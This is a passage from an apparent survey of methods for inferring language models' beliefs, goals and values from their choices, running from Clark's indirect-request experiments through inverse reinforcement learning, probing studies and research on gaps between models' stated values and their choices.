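Clark then inferred the merchants' interpretations from their responses. Let *q* be the probability that a merchant thinks the caller seriously wants an answer to her literal question, and *r* the probability that he thinks she wants the closing time. In Clark's model, the merchant answers the literal question with probability *q*. If he answers it, he adds the time with probability *r*, and if he doesn't, he always gives the time. He therefore gives only the literal answer with probability *q*(1 − *r*), both the answer and the time with probability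 *qr*, and only the time with probability 1 − *q*. For "Do you close before seven tonight?", 97 percent of merchants gave a classifiable response and 70 percent answered the literal question, so *q* is about 70/97, or 0.72. Since 57 percent answered it and added the time, *r* is about 57/70, or 0.81. For "Could you tell me…?", *q* is 0 because no merchant said "yes, I could".

The method works because the three responses correspond to different interpretations, and because Clark had 30 listeners instead of one. But a merchant who thinks the literal question is a mere courtesy may still answer it to be polite. If he does so half the time, he will say "yes" or "no" as often as a merchant with ordinary manners and a *q* of 0.5. Clark therefore has to assume that the merchants in one experiment were about equally polite whatever the wording. That is reasonable for merchants picked in the same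 way from the same telephone books, but it would be a bold assumption about two language models whose makers have trained them to be polite in different ways.

Clark's results also cast doubt on the choice between a request and a literal question. Most merchants who heard "Do you close before seven tonight?" responded to it as both. Clark and Schunk (1980), in *Polite responses to polite requests*, concluded from further experiments that people ordinarily work out both meanings of an indirect request. Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, similarly treat "Can you pass the salt?" as a question and a request at once. A hearer may reply, "No, sorry, I can't reach it". Clark also describes a conditional request, in which the speaker isn't sure the listener can do something but wants it done if he can. This may be the most natural reading of Task 1 in the window study, where the speaker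 doesn't know about the handle. If so, reporting the broken handle responds to everything she meant, and there is no answer to whether the listener understood a question or a request.

### Designing situations that separate the readings

The ratio is a reason to choose situations in which each reading calls for a different action. If the window works and the speaker is a surveyor with a checklist, a listener who hears a literal question says "yes", and one who hears a request opens the window. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*, by Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues, gives the example of a caregiver who asks a physically disabled person "can you open the door?" and may want to know the answer.

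Such situations are hard to collect. Sarathy and colleagues searched more than 15,000 utterances, from over 50 hours of people working together on tasks, for pairs in which nearly the same words were an indirect request in one context and a literal question in another. They found 20 such pairs. They report that an earlier attempt to crowdsource them produced very few, and that experts seem to be needed to write at least some of them. A test drawn from ordinary conversation will consist mainly of remarks whose usual reading is right, so a model that always follows the usual reading will do well on it.

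A tester should also change one belief at a time. In the window study, both characters' knowledge changes between Tasks 1 and 2, so a change of action could come from either. Tasks 3 and 5 differ in whether the listener's memories include what the speaker knows. Tasks 4 and 5 make a cleaner comparison because only the speaker's belief differs, and the expected action changes with it. In both tasks, the listener knows about the handle and knows what the speaker believes.

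*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the same rule inside a model. Its system stores an agent's beliefs and desires as explicit probabilities, so a researcher can change one and see how the predicted goal changes. According to the paper, prompting a language model gives no access to such a state. A tester can still edit the story to see whether a described belief affects the model's choice, but this doesn't show how the model represents that belief.

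Items that come in pairs should be scored in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right. As with the car-wash questions, a model that always gives the same answer then scores zero, and one that picks at random from four options gets a quarter of the items right but only a sixteenth of the pairs. Scoring in pairs also helps because success on one item may not distinguish between two kinds of listener. If a listener who considers what the speaker knows and one who simply mentions any obstacle he is aware of both choose the expected action in Task 4 with probability 0.9, success there favours neither. If the first chooses correctly in Task 5 with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1 (these numbers are also invented), a correct choice there multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by eight, which raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.89.

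### From the action back to the belief

Researchers can turn the mapping problem into a test. Someone who understands how beliefs and desires produce actions should be able to predict an action from a state of mind and infer a state of mind from an action. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* distinguishes causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which only links cues about mental states to the behaviour that usually follows. Either kind can produce a correct prediction. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the causal kind by checking whether a model's predictions of actions agree with its inferences about mental states.

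ContainerWorld and MovieWorld are two small worlds with the same logic, so every situation in one has a counterpart in the other. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he may like both fruits or dislike one of them. The model has to predict which container he will open. In MovieWorld, a visitor to a foreign film festival chooses between a screening in 5 minutes and one in 90 minutes. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and like Jason, the visitor has beliefs about the options and tastes of his own.

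GPT-4o's predictions agreed best, in both worlds, with a set of rules that combine beliefs, desires and the effort of getting there. Judged on those predictions alone, the model seems to reason about minds much as people do. But its answers in one world were a poor guide to its answers in the other:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| the action | 0.48 |
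| the belief | 0.78 |
| the desire | 0.18 |
| the belief and the desire together | 0.39 |

A model with a single, general understanding of how minds work should score close to 1 on all of these. The belief figure comes nearest, and the desire figure is very low. Part of the reason may be that most actions in these worlds are weak evidence of desires. Under the human-like rules, Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. He does so in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, and opens the box in the other 23, or 85 percent. An observer who sees him open the box can rule out little and has to rely on general assumptions about what people like. A sensible observer might assume that most people like both apples and oranges but be less sure that most people like both action films and romances. The observer's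 answers about fruit and films would then differ even if the reasoning was sound.

There is a similar doubt about the action figure, because waiting 85 minutes for a film may not be the same sacrifice as walking 50 steps for an apple. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to time explains why GPT-4o agreed less with the rules in MovieWorld. Answers from people in both worlds would show how closely the two should match, but the study did not collect any.

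The next test stayed within one world so that differences between fruit and films couldn't matter. Muchovej and colleagues had GPT-4o infer a belief or a desire from an action, gave the inferred state back to the model as a premise, and checked whether it then predicted the original action. If it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes oranges, it should predict that he will walk to the basket when told that he dislikes oranges and has the same beliefs as before. This standard is lenient because the inference need not be correct or one that a person would make. They also applied a stricter standard, using Bayes' rule to calculate from the model's own predictions how likely each state should be. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both standards in both worlds.

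Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but a shortfall alone can't show that. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, whose desire questions pair every combination of beliefs with both actions. For five of the nine combinations, such as when Jason thinks the box holds both fruits, no desire would send him to the basket under the human-like rules. If the test kept the items that pair those beliefs with a trip to the basket, even a perfect reasoner would have failed them, because no answer about his desires could predict that trip.

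Passing the test would also have limits. *MetaMind* (2026) uses the same criterion to train agents. Each agent learns to infer, from its own past behaviour, beliefs and goals that reproduce its actions, and can then apply what it has learned to other agents. *MetaMind* calls such states behaviourally sufficient, which is a weak requirement when many states lead to the same action. In ContainerWorld, a belief and a desire drawn at random would reproduce a trip to the box 85 percent of the time but a trip to the basket only 15 percent of the time, so a trip to the basket is a much better test.

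The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its results are no guide to the models of late 2026. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to behave similarly but did not test any. The lasting contribution is the method, which works without an answer key because it finds contradictions between a model's own answers.

### Whose idea of a fitting action counts?

Most action-based tests need a key, and somebody has to decide what goes in it. Lombardi and Lenci set the expected actions themselves. In Sarathy and colleagues' paper, three of the authors agreed on what each utterance meant. *ZenGen* (2026), a scheme of social skills for language models, classifies "Can you close the window?" as a directive, not a question about ability. That is usually right, but a key based on it would mark down a model that answered the surveyor literally.

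A tester can ask a larger group of people instead. This works well if they agree, as at least 17 of Zhou and colleagues' 20 raters did on every item they judged. The readers in Trott and Bergen's experiments agreed much less about whether a remark was a request. If the answer key were the majority's choice in each condition, an average reader would score 73 percent in the first experiment and 71 percent in the second. A model that scored 73 percent in the first experiment would match the average reader, while one that scored 100 percent would agree with the majority far more often than most people do. The tester should therefore report the human score next to the model's, or give credit in proportion to how many people chose each action.

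Muchovej and colleagues object to the usual practice of treating adult human answers as the truth, because a model could have a coherent understanding of minds that differs from the human one. Their rules for Jason provide a computed key, as do the shortest plans in Li and colleagues' simulators. A computed key is consistent and open to inspection, but it still depends on human judgements about the goal and the costs. Under the rules, Jason should cross the room when he thinks that only the basket holds a fruit he likes. But if he would rather eat nothing than walk 50 steps, he should never choose the basket.

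Costs of this kind are harder to specify when other people are involved. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) considers Alice and Bob, who share dishes from a Mexican food truck. Eating from the same plate may feel ordinary to a couple and uncomfortable to two coworkers, even when the food and their appetites are the same. The paper treats a relationship as changing the cost of an action, much as a wall changes the cost of a route. A program can then compute what Alice should do, but only after someone specifies how awkward coworkers find sharing a plate, and people will differ about that.

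A computed key is therefore the better choice for a task with a stated goal and known costs, such as putting a clean mug on a table. For requests and favours, the tester has to say whose judgement the key represents. To test whether a model would make a good assistant, the best judge is the person who made the request. She knows whether she wanted the window open or just to be cooler, and she can accept the fan even if no list of options included it. But her satisfaction is a poor guide to how the model understood her, because she would be just as pleased with an assistant that turns on every fan it finds regardless of the request.

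## Inferring beliefs and goals together from choices

A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may expect dry weather, or she may not mind getting wet. Suppose she thinks rain has probability *p*, and she dislikes getting wet by an amount *r* and carrying the umbrella by an amount *c*. She leaves it behind when *pr* < *c*. If *c* is 1, she does this when she hates getting wet but is confident it will stay dry (*p* = 0.1, *r* = 5, so *pr* = 0.5), and also when she expects rain but hardly minds getting wet (*p* = 0.9, *r* = 1, so *pr* = 0.9). An observer can infer from her choice only that *pr* is below 1.

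When a model's goal is unknown, the tester has to infer both its beliefs and its goal from the same behaviour. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model a task, so they only had to explain how it interpreted the situation and what it decided. Philosophers and economists worked on the problem for decades before anyone tested a language model.

### Two unknowns and a set of bets

In a 1980 essay collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the philosopher Donald Davidson describes a choice as the result of two unknowns: how strongly a person believes various things and how much she values the possible outcomes. An observer who knew either her beliefs or her values could work out the other from her choices. Davidson credits Frank Ramsey, whose essay appeared in 1931, with showing how to work out both from simple choices alone.

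Ramsey's solution is to look for an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Say she likes the theatre better than the cinema, and call their values to her *a* and *b*. The observer offers two bets on some event to which she gives an unknown probability *q*. One bet pays a theatre ticket if the event happens and a cinema ticket if it doesn't, and the other pays the reverse. The difference in their value to her is

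[*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*] − [(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*] = (2*q* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

Since *a* and *b* differ, she can be indifferent between the bets only if *q* is ½. The observer now knows one of her beliefs without knowing how much she prefers the theatre.

The observer can then use that event to measure how much she values different outcomes. The observer sets the value of the theatre at 1 and the cinema at 0. If she likes a concert exactly as much as an even chance of the theatre or the cinema, the concert is worth 0.5 to her, and further even-chance bets give the other values on the scale. Once the observer knows these values, they can measure her other beliefs. If she likes the concert exactly as much as a bet that gives her the theatre if it rains and the cinema otherwise, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5. The observer can then learn something about how much she minds getting wet from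 her decision about the umbrella.

The method works only if her choices are consistent and the event has no value to her in itself. Somebody who hates going out in the rain may value a theatre ticket less on a wet evening, so her willingness to bet on rain for a ticket would reflect both how likely she thinks rain is and how much she dislikes it. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) uses this kind of assumption to detect a false belief. If a person accepts worse odds to bet on tails after a run of heads, and she values money the same however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. Without that assumption, she might simply enjoy betting on a change.

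Davidson adds meaning as a third unknown. An experimenter who describes the bets in words assumes that the person choosing understands those words the same way. To avoid this assumption, Davidson proposes starting from a person's preference that one sentence rather than another be true, before anyone has interpreted either sentence. He argues that once the observer has identified words like "and" and "not", Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory can extract beliefs and values from such preferences. In his view, those beliefs and values then help determine what the sentences mean. A language model's options are always sentences, so a tester who infers a model's goal from the option it picks has assumed an interpretation of that option.

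Several combinations of belief, value and meaning will still fit what a person does. Davidson thinks this is no more troubling than being able to give a weight in grams or in ounces. He can accept it because he assumes a good deal of rationality from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he holds that interpretation is possible only under the principle of charity, by which an interpreter treats a speaker's beliefs as largely true and coherent.

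### What economists infer from choices

Under the theory of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, someone who picks *x* when she could have had *y* reveals that she prefers *x* to *y*. The main consistency condition, the weak axiom, is that she should then never pick *y* when *x* is available. An economist can check whether her choices meet this condition without asking what she thinks or feels.

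Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) objects that choices can't be judged consistent or inconsistent on their own, because the judgement always depends on something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes his best-known example. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. If *x* is taking nothing, and *y* and *z* are the apples, she picks *x* from {*x*, *y*} but *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. This breaks the weak axiom, but anyone who knows about table manners would understand her choices.

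In Sen's other example, the extra option changes what a person believes. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and he accepts. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. Again, the extra option reverses his choice between the original two, tea and staying at home. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by separating the options from their consequences. The guest likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine. When he is offered only tea, he thinks the house is probably drug-free. When he is also offered cocaine, he learns that it isn't, so the same preferences keep him at home.

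The same thing can happen in a test that gives a model a list of actions. A tester who adds "call the police" to Tom's options may only mean to offer another choice, but the model may take it as a sign that the backpack is stolen. If the model then stops choosing to tell Anne where the backpack is, its goal may still be the same.

Bossert and Suzumura make the apple choices consistent by adding the norm to the theory. They list the pairs of a menu and an option that the norm forbids, here taking *y* from {*x*, *y*}, and require the person's choice to be best only among the remaining options. The guest's behaviour then fits a stable liking for apples, but it is evidence of that liking only if the observer knows the norm independently. An observer free to invent norms could forbid every option the person didn't choose, and any behaviour would then count as consistent, even with complete indifference.

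In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) wants economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference. A person's choices depend on what she expects to follow, so they reveal her preferences only to an observer who knows her beliefs. Hausman thinks the theory's defenders turned a reasonable concern for testability into a mistaken ban on mentioning subjective states, and he finds the mistake especially clear in game theory. In the inspection game that Sohail and colleagues used, for instance, a worker who shirks may not care about being caught, or may expect that the employer won't inspect. Some philosophers have since defended revealed preference, but Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that their defences fail.

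Hausman seems right about any test in which the outcome of an action is uncertain. When a model chooses between outcomes that the prompt fully describes, the simple theory may be an adequate approximation, provided the model has understood the description.

### Recovering a goal from behaviour

Computer scientists study a similar problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents the original version, in which the observer knows how each action changes the world and assumes that the behaviour is optimal.

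Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition that a reward function must meet. Let *V*(*s*′) be the total future reward that an agent can expect from state *s*′ if it carries on as observed, with later rewards discounted. If the agent takes action *a*\* in state *s*, then for every other action *a*,

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′),

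where both sums run over the possible next states. In words, no other action may lead to a better future on average.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because *V* is then zero in every state and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 whatever the agent does. Any other constant reward also satisfies it, as Martin notes in another lecture. Even after assuming perfect rationality and complete knowledge of the environment, the observer can't rule out that the agent has no preferences.

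Researchers have therefore made further assumptions. Ng and Russell look for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. Many later methods drop the assumption of perfect rationality and assume that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value, so it makes random mistakes but rarely serious ones.

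| Method | What the observer takes for granted | What the observer can then infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey's bets | consistent choices, an event with no value in itself, bets that both sides understand alike | degrees of belief and relative values |
| Revealed preference | stable preferences, and beliefs that the menu doesn't change | a ranking of the options |
| Ng and Russell | optimal behaviour in a known environment, and a preference for wide margins | a reward that fits |
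| Abbeel and Ng | a reward built from known features | how to do the task that the expert demonstrates |
| Noisy rationality | random mistakes, with costly ones rarer | the reward most likely to have produced the choices |

All five assume something about how well the agent chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens without that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p* that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

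Every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the agent's policy *π*, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce *π* regardless. More data can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. An assistant that acts on a guessed reward function may therefore perform very badly according to the true one.

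Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science when too many fit, doesn't work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce *π*, so none can be much simpler than *π*. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than *π*. One combines zero reward with a planner that always produces *π*. Another combines a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever *π* does.

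Simplicity also can't tell a goal from its opposite. Define a planner −*p* that treats every reward as if it had a minus sign in front. The two minus signs then cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*.

A woman carries her umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones. She may want to stay dry without carrying an umbrella she doesn't need, and choose well. Alternatively, she may want to get soaked on wet days and carry an umbrella on dry ones, and always make the worst possible choice. Both descriptions will always predict the same behaviour, and the absurd second one is only a couple of symbols longer.

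Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd pairs. They support this by pointing to the many details a sensible account must contain, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account would tie with the absurd ones, so simplicity still would not single it out. The results also require a programming language in which operations like negation are short, but that is a mild requirement.

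Nobody believes that the woman longs to be soaked, so people must be using some other assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour normative, and observation can't supply them. Davidson's charity is one such assumption. It rules out the interpretation that the woman always defeats her own purposes, but it gives wrong answers about agents that make systematic mistakes. JEV, one of the fast models that Li and colleagues tested, often skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one. An observer who assumed that JEV chose well might conclude that it prefers giving refunds to sending replacements. Assuming that mistakes are random doesn't prevent this either, because a recurring error is then counted as a preference.

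Armstrong and Mindermann end with a case in which looking inside the agent might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice decides to stay in. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and think, judging by his confidence, that he will win. These goals are opposites, but staying in is the right move under either explanation because her beliefs differ too.

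If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when her chances are good or when they are poor. This works only if a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. With a brain or a neural network, the observer has to establish what each internal quantity represents. Alternatively, he can watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. He then knows what she believes and has only her goal left to infer, assuming she is trying to get what she wants.

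### Estimating a model's beliefs and values

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure both the beliefs and the goals of a language model. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 maze with a key, a locked door and a goal square. At every step, the model sees the whole maze and whether it has the key, reasons in writing, and moves one square. The data consist of 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

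The researchers inferred the model's beliefs by training classifiers, called probes, to predict from its internal activations where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together the probes give a probability for each possible state. To infer the model's values, they used inverse reinforcement learning with noisy rationality, fitting a function that assigns a value to each state so that the model's moves would tend to lead to the states with the highest values. They did both twice, once for moves the model made after reasoning and once for moves they forced it to make immediately.

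They then calculated the expected regret of each move. This is how much value the move loses compared with the best move in each possible state, averaged over the states according to the probabilities from the probes. It splits exactly into two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

The belief-action gap is how much value the agent loses by not making the best single move given those probabilities. The value of perfect information is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true state before choosing.

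Suppose Tom wants to pick up Anne's backpack and thinks it is in the kitchen with probability 0.8 and in the office with probability 0.2. Looking in the right room is worth 1 and looking in the wrong one 0. Tom goes to the office. Given his beliefs, the kitchen had an expected value of 0.8 and the office 0.2, so his belief-action gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If he had known where the backpack was, he could have expected 1 instead of 0.8, so perfect information was worth 0.2. His expected regret is the sum of the two, 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If he had gone to the kitchen, it would have been 0.2, all of it due to uncertainty.

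| Average over all decisions | Forced move, no reasoning | Move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by more than 40 percent with reasoning, while the value of perfect information rose. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, on the 762 decisions from states that were not in the probes' training data.

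The estimates behind these figures have serious weaknesses. On states left out of the fitting, the estimated values predicted 45.2 percent of the moves made after reasoning and 29.2 percent of the forced moves, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent. The researchers warn against comparing the two percentages directly, because the forced moves were much less evenly spread over the directions. In both cases the values got more than half of the moves wrong, so they are only a rough guide to a model's goals.

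The values are also fitted to the same moves they are used to judge. If the fitted values were zero everywhere, the gap would be zero for any behaviour, just as zero reward passes Ng and Russell's test. If the beliefs were right and the values predicted every move perfectly, the gap would also be zero, whatever the model was trying to do. A smaller gap after reasoning may therefore be partly due to the value function fitting those moves better.

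The probes cause a different problem. They identified the agent's exact square in 34.8 percent of unfamiliar states before reasoning but only 13.1 percent after it, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. Poorer probe readings can shrink the gap by themselves. If a poorer probe put Tom's beliefs at 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the same walk to the office would have a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the value of perfect information would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The measured gap and value of perfect information moved in the same directions. On the 2,465 decisions for which every probe's best guess was correct, the gap still fell from 0.514 to 0.288, but the probabilities also became more spread out, so this check doesn't rule out the probes as the cause of the drop.

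A probe's reading can become vaguer even when the model knows no less, because the model's activations may mostly concern the move just before it moves. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly about its surroundings, its uncertainty fell slightly around the point where it settled on a move, and its accuracy hardly changed. In 15 states it correctly reported every neighbouring wall, while the probes made mistakes.

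### What internal measurements add

Measuring a model's internals can give a tester evidence about its beliefs or its goals that doesn't come from the choice itself. Whether this is possible even in principle depends on what beliefs are. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) distinguishes the view that beliefs and preferences only redescribe behaviour from the view that they are real phenomena, much like electrons, and defends the second view for economics. If beliefs only redescribed behaviour, a probe could at best help to predict behaviour, because there would be no separate belief for it to measure.

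On the realist view, a tester still has to show that a probe measures a belief. Okcu and colleagues trained their probes on the true state of the maze, so a successful probe shows that the activations carry information about where the agent is. It doesn't show where the model takes the agent to be. The two locations differ when the model is mistaken, and those are the cases that interest a tester.

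A study also has to show that the model uses the information. The researchers found a place in the activations that predicted how decided the model was, and edited the activations there to try to change its move. Pushing them in the direction associated with a certain move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations for a dozen words or word fragments with those from another decision redirected the move in at most 20.8 percent of cases. Editing the written reasoning had far more effect. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice switched its preferred move every time when the model was less than 70 percent sure, and in 62.5 percent of cases when it was at least 95 percent sure. Adding a neutral sentence switched it in 9.6 percent of cases.

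The model's reports during its reasoning support the idea that beliefs and decisions can change separately. Its preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions the researchers examined, but at least one of its six answers about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. This evidence doesn't depend on the fitted values, because the maze determines which moves are good.

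The study doesn't measure the model's goals independently of its moves. In another maze, the researchers fitted the value function to a perfect planner's moves instead of the model's own, and it predicted 96.0 percent of them, compared with 45.4 percent for the model's moves. They take this to mean that the activations contain a clearer ranking of good moves than the model's behaviour shows. But a perfect planner follows one consistent ranking of states, while the model's moves vary from one attempt to the next, so the planner's moves would be easier to predict in any case. The result also doesn't show that the model has the same goals as the planner.

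The value function also looks only one step ahead, so a model that wants to reach the door but plans a bad route will appear to like dead ends. Probing beliefs more accurately wouldn't correct this. A tester could instead score each state by its distance from the task's goal, and still use the probes to measure beliefs. The values would no longer depend on the moves being judged, but the tester would have to assume that the model had adopted the task's goal as its own. That assumption is reasonable for a maze with a marked exit, but not for a test of what a model values, since the test is meant to find the model's goal. In that case the tester has to establish what the model believes some other way, for example by telling it exactly what each option will lead to and checking that it has understood.

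## Stated values and values shown in choices

If Tom knows that Anne is walking to the wrong room and keeps eating his lunch, his choice is evidence of how much he cares about helping her. A tester could also ask him whether he values being helpful. A test of values has no answer key, so when what he says conflicts with what he chose, the tester has to decide which to trust.

The argument for trusting choices goes as follows:

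1. Testers want to know what a model is disposed to do when people use it.
2. A model's self-reports are a poor guide to what it chooses in concrete situations.
3. Choices in test situations resemble the model's behaviour in use more closely than its self-reports do.
4. Testers should therefore read a model's values from its choices.

Most of the research concerns the claim about self-reports. The argument also depends on test choices resembling behaviour in use, because self-reports and test choices could disagree and both be bad predictors of that behaviour.

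One reason to distrust self-reports is that they hardly differ between models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which models agreed almost perfectly on their stated values, far more than people do, but their behaviour often departed from those values. If every model describes itself the same way, the descriptions can't predict how the models will differ.

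### Comparing what models say with what they pick

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values models state with the actions they choose. It covers 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as loyalty, creativity and social power. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, for example work in India. Seven models rated their agreement with each value in each setting. In a separate task, the models chose between two short descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The researchers averaged the results over eight wordings, reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree", and compared the rating with the choice for each of the 7,392 combinations of value and setting.

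Statement and choice disagreed in 14 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other models in between. The paper's main measure makes the gap look much larger. It is an F1 score,

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*),

where *b* is the number of pairs in which the model rejects the value both times, and *m* is the number of mismatches. Pairs in which the model accepts the value both times don't count, although "agree" makes up 70 to 80 percent of all responses.

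Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values in its statements and 20 in its choices, with 10 values rejected in both. Its statements match its choices for 80 values, but its F1 score is only (2 × 10)/(20 + 20) = 0.5. If the choices were unrelated to the statements, about 4 values would be rejected in both, giving 68 matches and a score of 0.2. The actual scores ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues give about 0.3 as the score for random guessing. For most models, statements therefore gave some information about choices but did not reliably predict which values the model would reject.

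Some mismatches may come from answering habits. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then picked the action that expresses it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, accepting the value and picking the action against it in 903 of 1,106 mismatches. If a model tends to pick one kind of option regardless of the value, its choices are weak evidence of its values.

The actions are also open to interpretation. In a scenario about work in India, one model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as endorsing social power, but someone who dislikes dominating people might do the same to get a project finished. When 27 annotators checked a sample of 90 items, they judged 88 percent of the actions correct. Flawed items could therefore account for a sizeable part of a mismatch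 rate of 14 to 19 percent.

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete cases. It put 23 general questions to models in ten wordings each, and presented the related cases in separate conversations. One question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In a related case, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits somebody else. The study measured deviation, the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices followed that principle. A model that endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten but follows it in half of the cases has a deviation of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

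Not all of these large differences are inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the related case, the model plays Peter and has to choose between Veronica, who looks average and earns $90,000, and Flora, who is very attractive and earns $70,000. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose Veronica without contradicting itself. The measure also ignores the direction of a difference, so random variation in a few answers is enough to raise the average above zero.

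### Advice that doesn't match the self-report

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) made sure that the self-report and the choice concerned the same tendency. They took statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them to describe how a model gives advice, such as recommending that people try to see the other side when they are upset with someone. Then they built scenarios in which a user asks for advice and the statement favours one of two actions. Three people checked every scenario, and ten others said which action they preferred in each of the 2,262 that passed. The 25 models replied in their own words, and another model sorted the replies.

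In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All human raters preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking immediately. To compare the models' advice with their self-reports, the researchers used only scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of people agreed on what to do, because a model might reasonably depart from its usual tendency when one action is clearly better. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

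This contrast is less striking than it sounds, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive advice. The percentage depends on how tempting the scenarios make the impulsive action. Across all the impulsiveness scenarios, contested or not, people preferred the impulsive action about 42 percent of the time.

The order of the models is better evidence, since it doesn't require a common scale. A model that reported more of a trait than other models often didn't show more of it in its advice. Self-reports and advice also failed to match within single models. For several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less often its advice tended to follow it. Taubenfeld and colleagues take this as a sign that the self-reports don't predict the advice at all, and warn against treating it as a stable reversal that a tester could use to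 predict the advice.

### How neutral answers change the gap

All three studies made the models choose one side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measured gap between stated values and choices therefore reflects the method as well as the model. A model may strongly prefer one option, have no preference, or need more information, but a forced choice records all three as a choice of one side.

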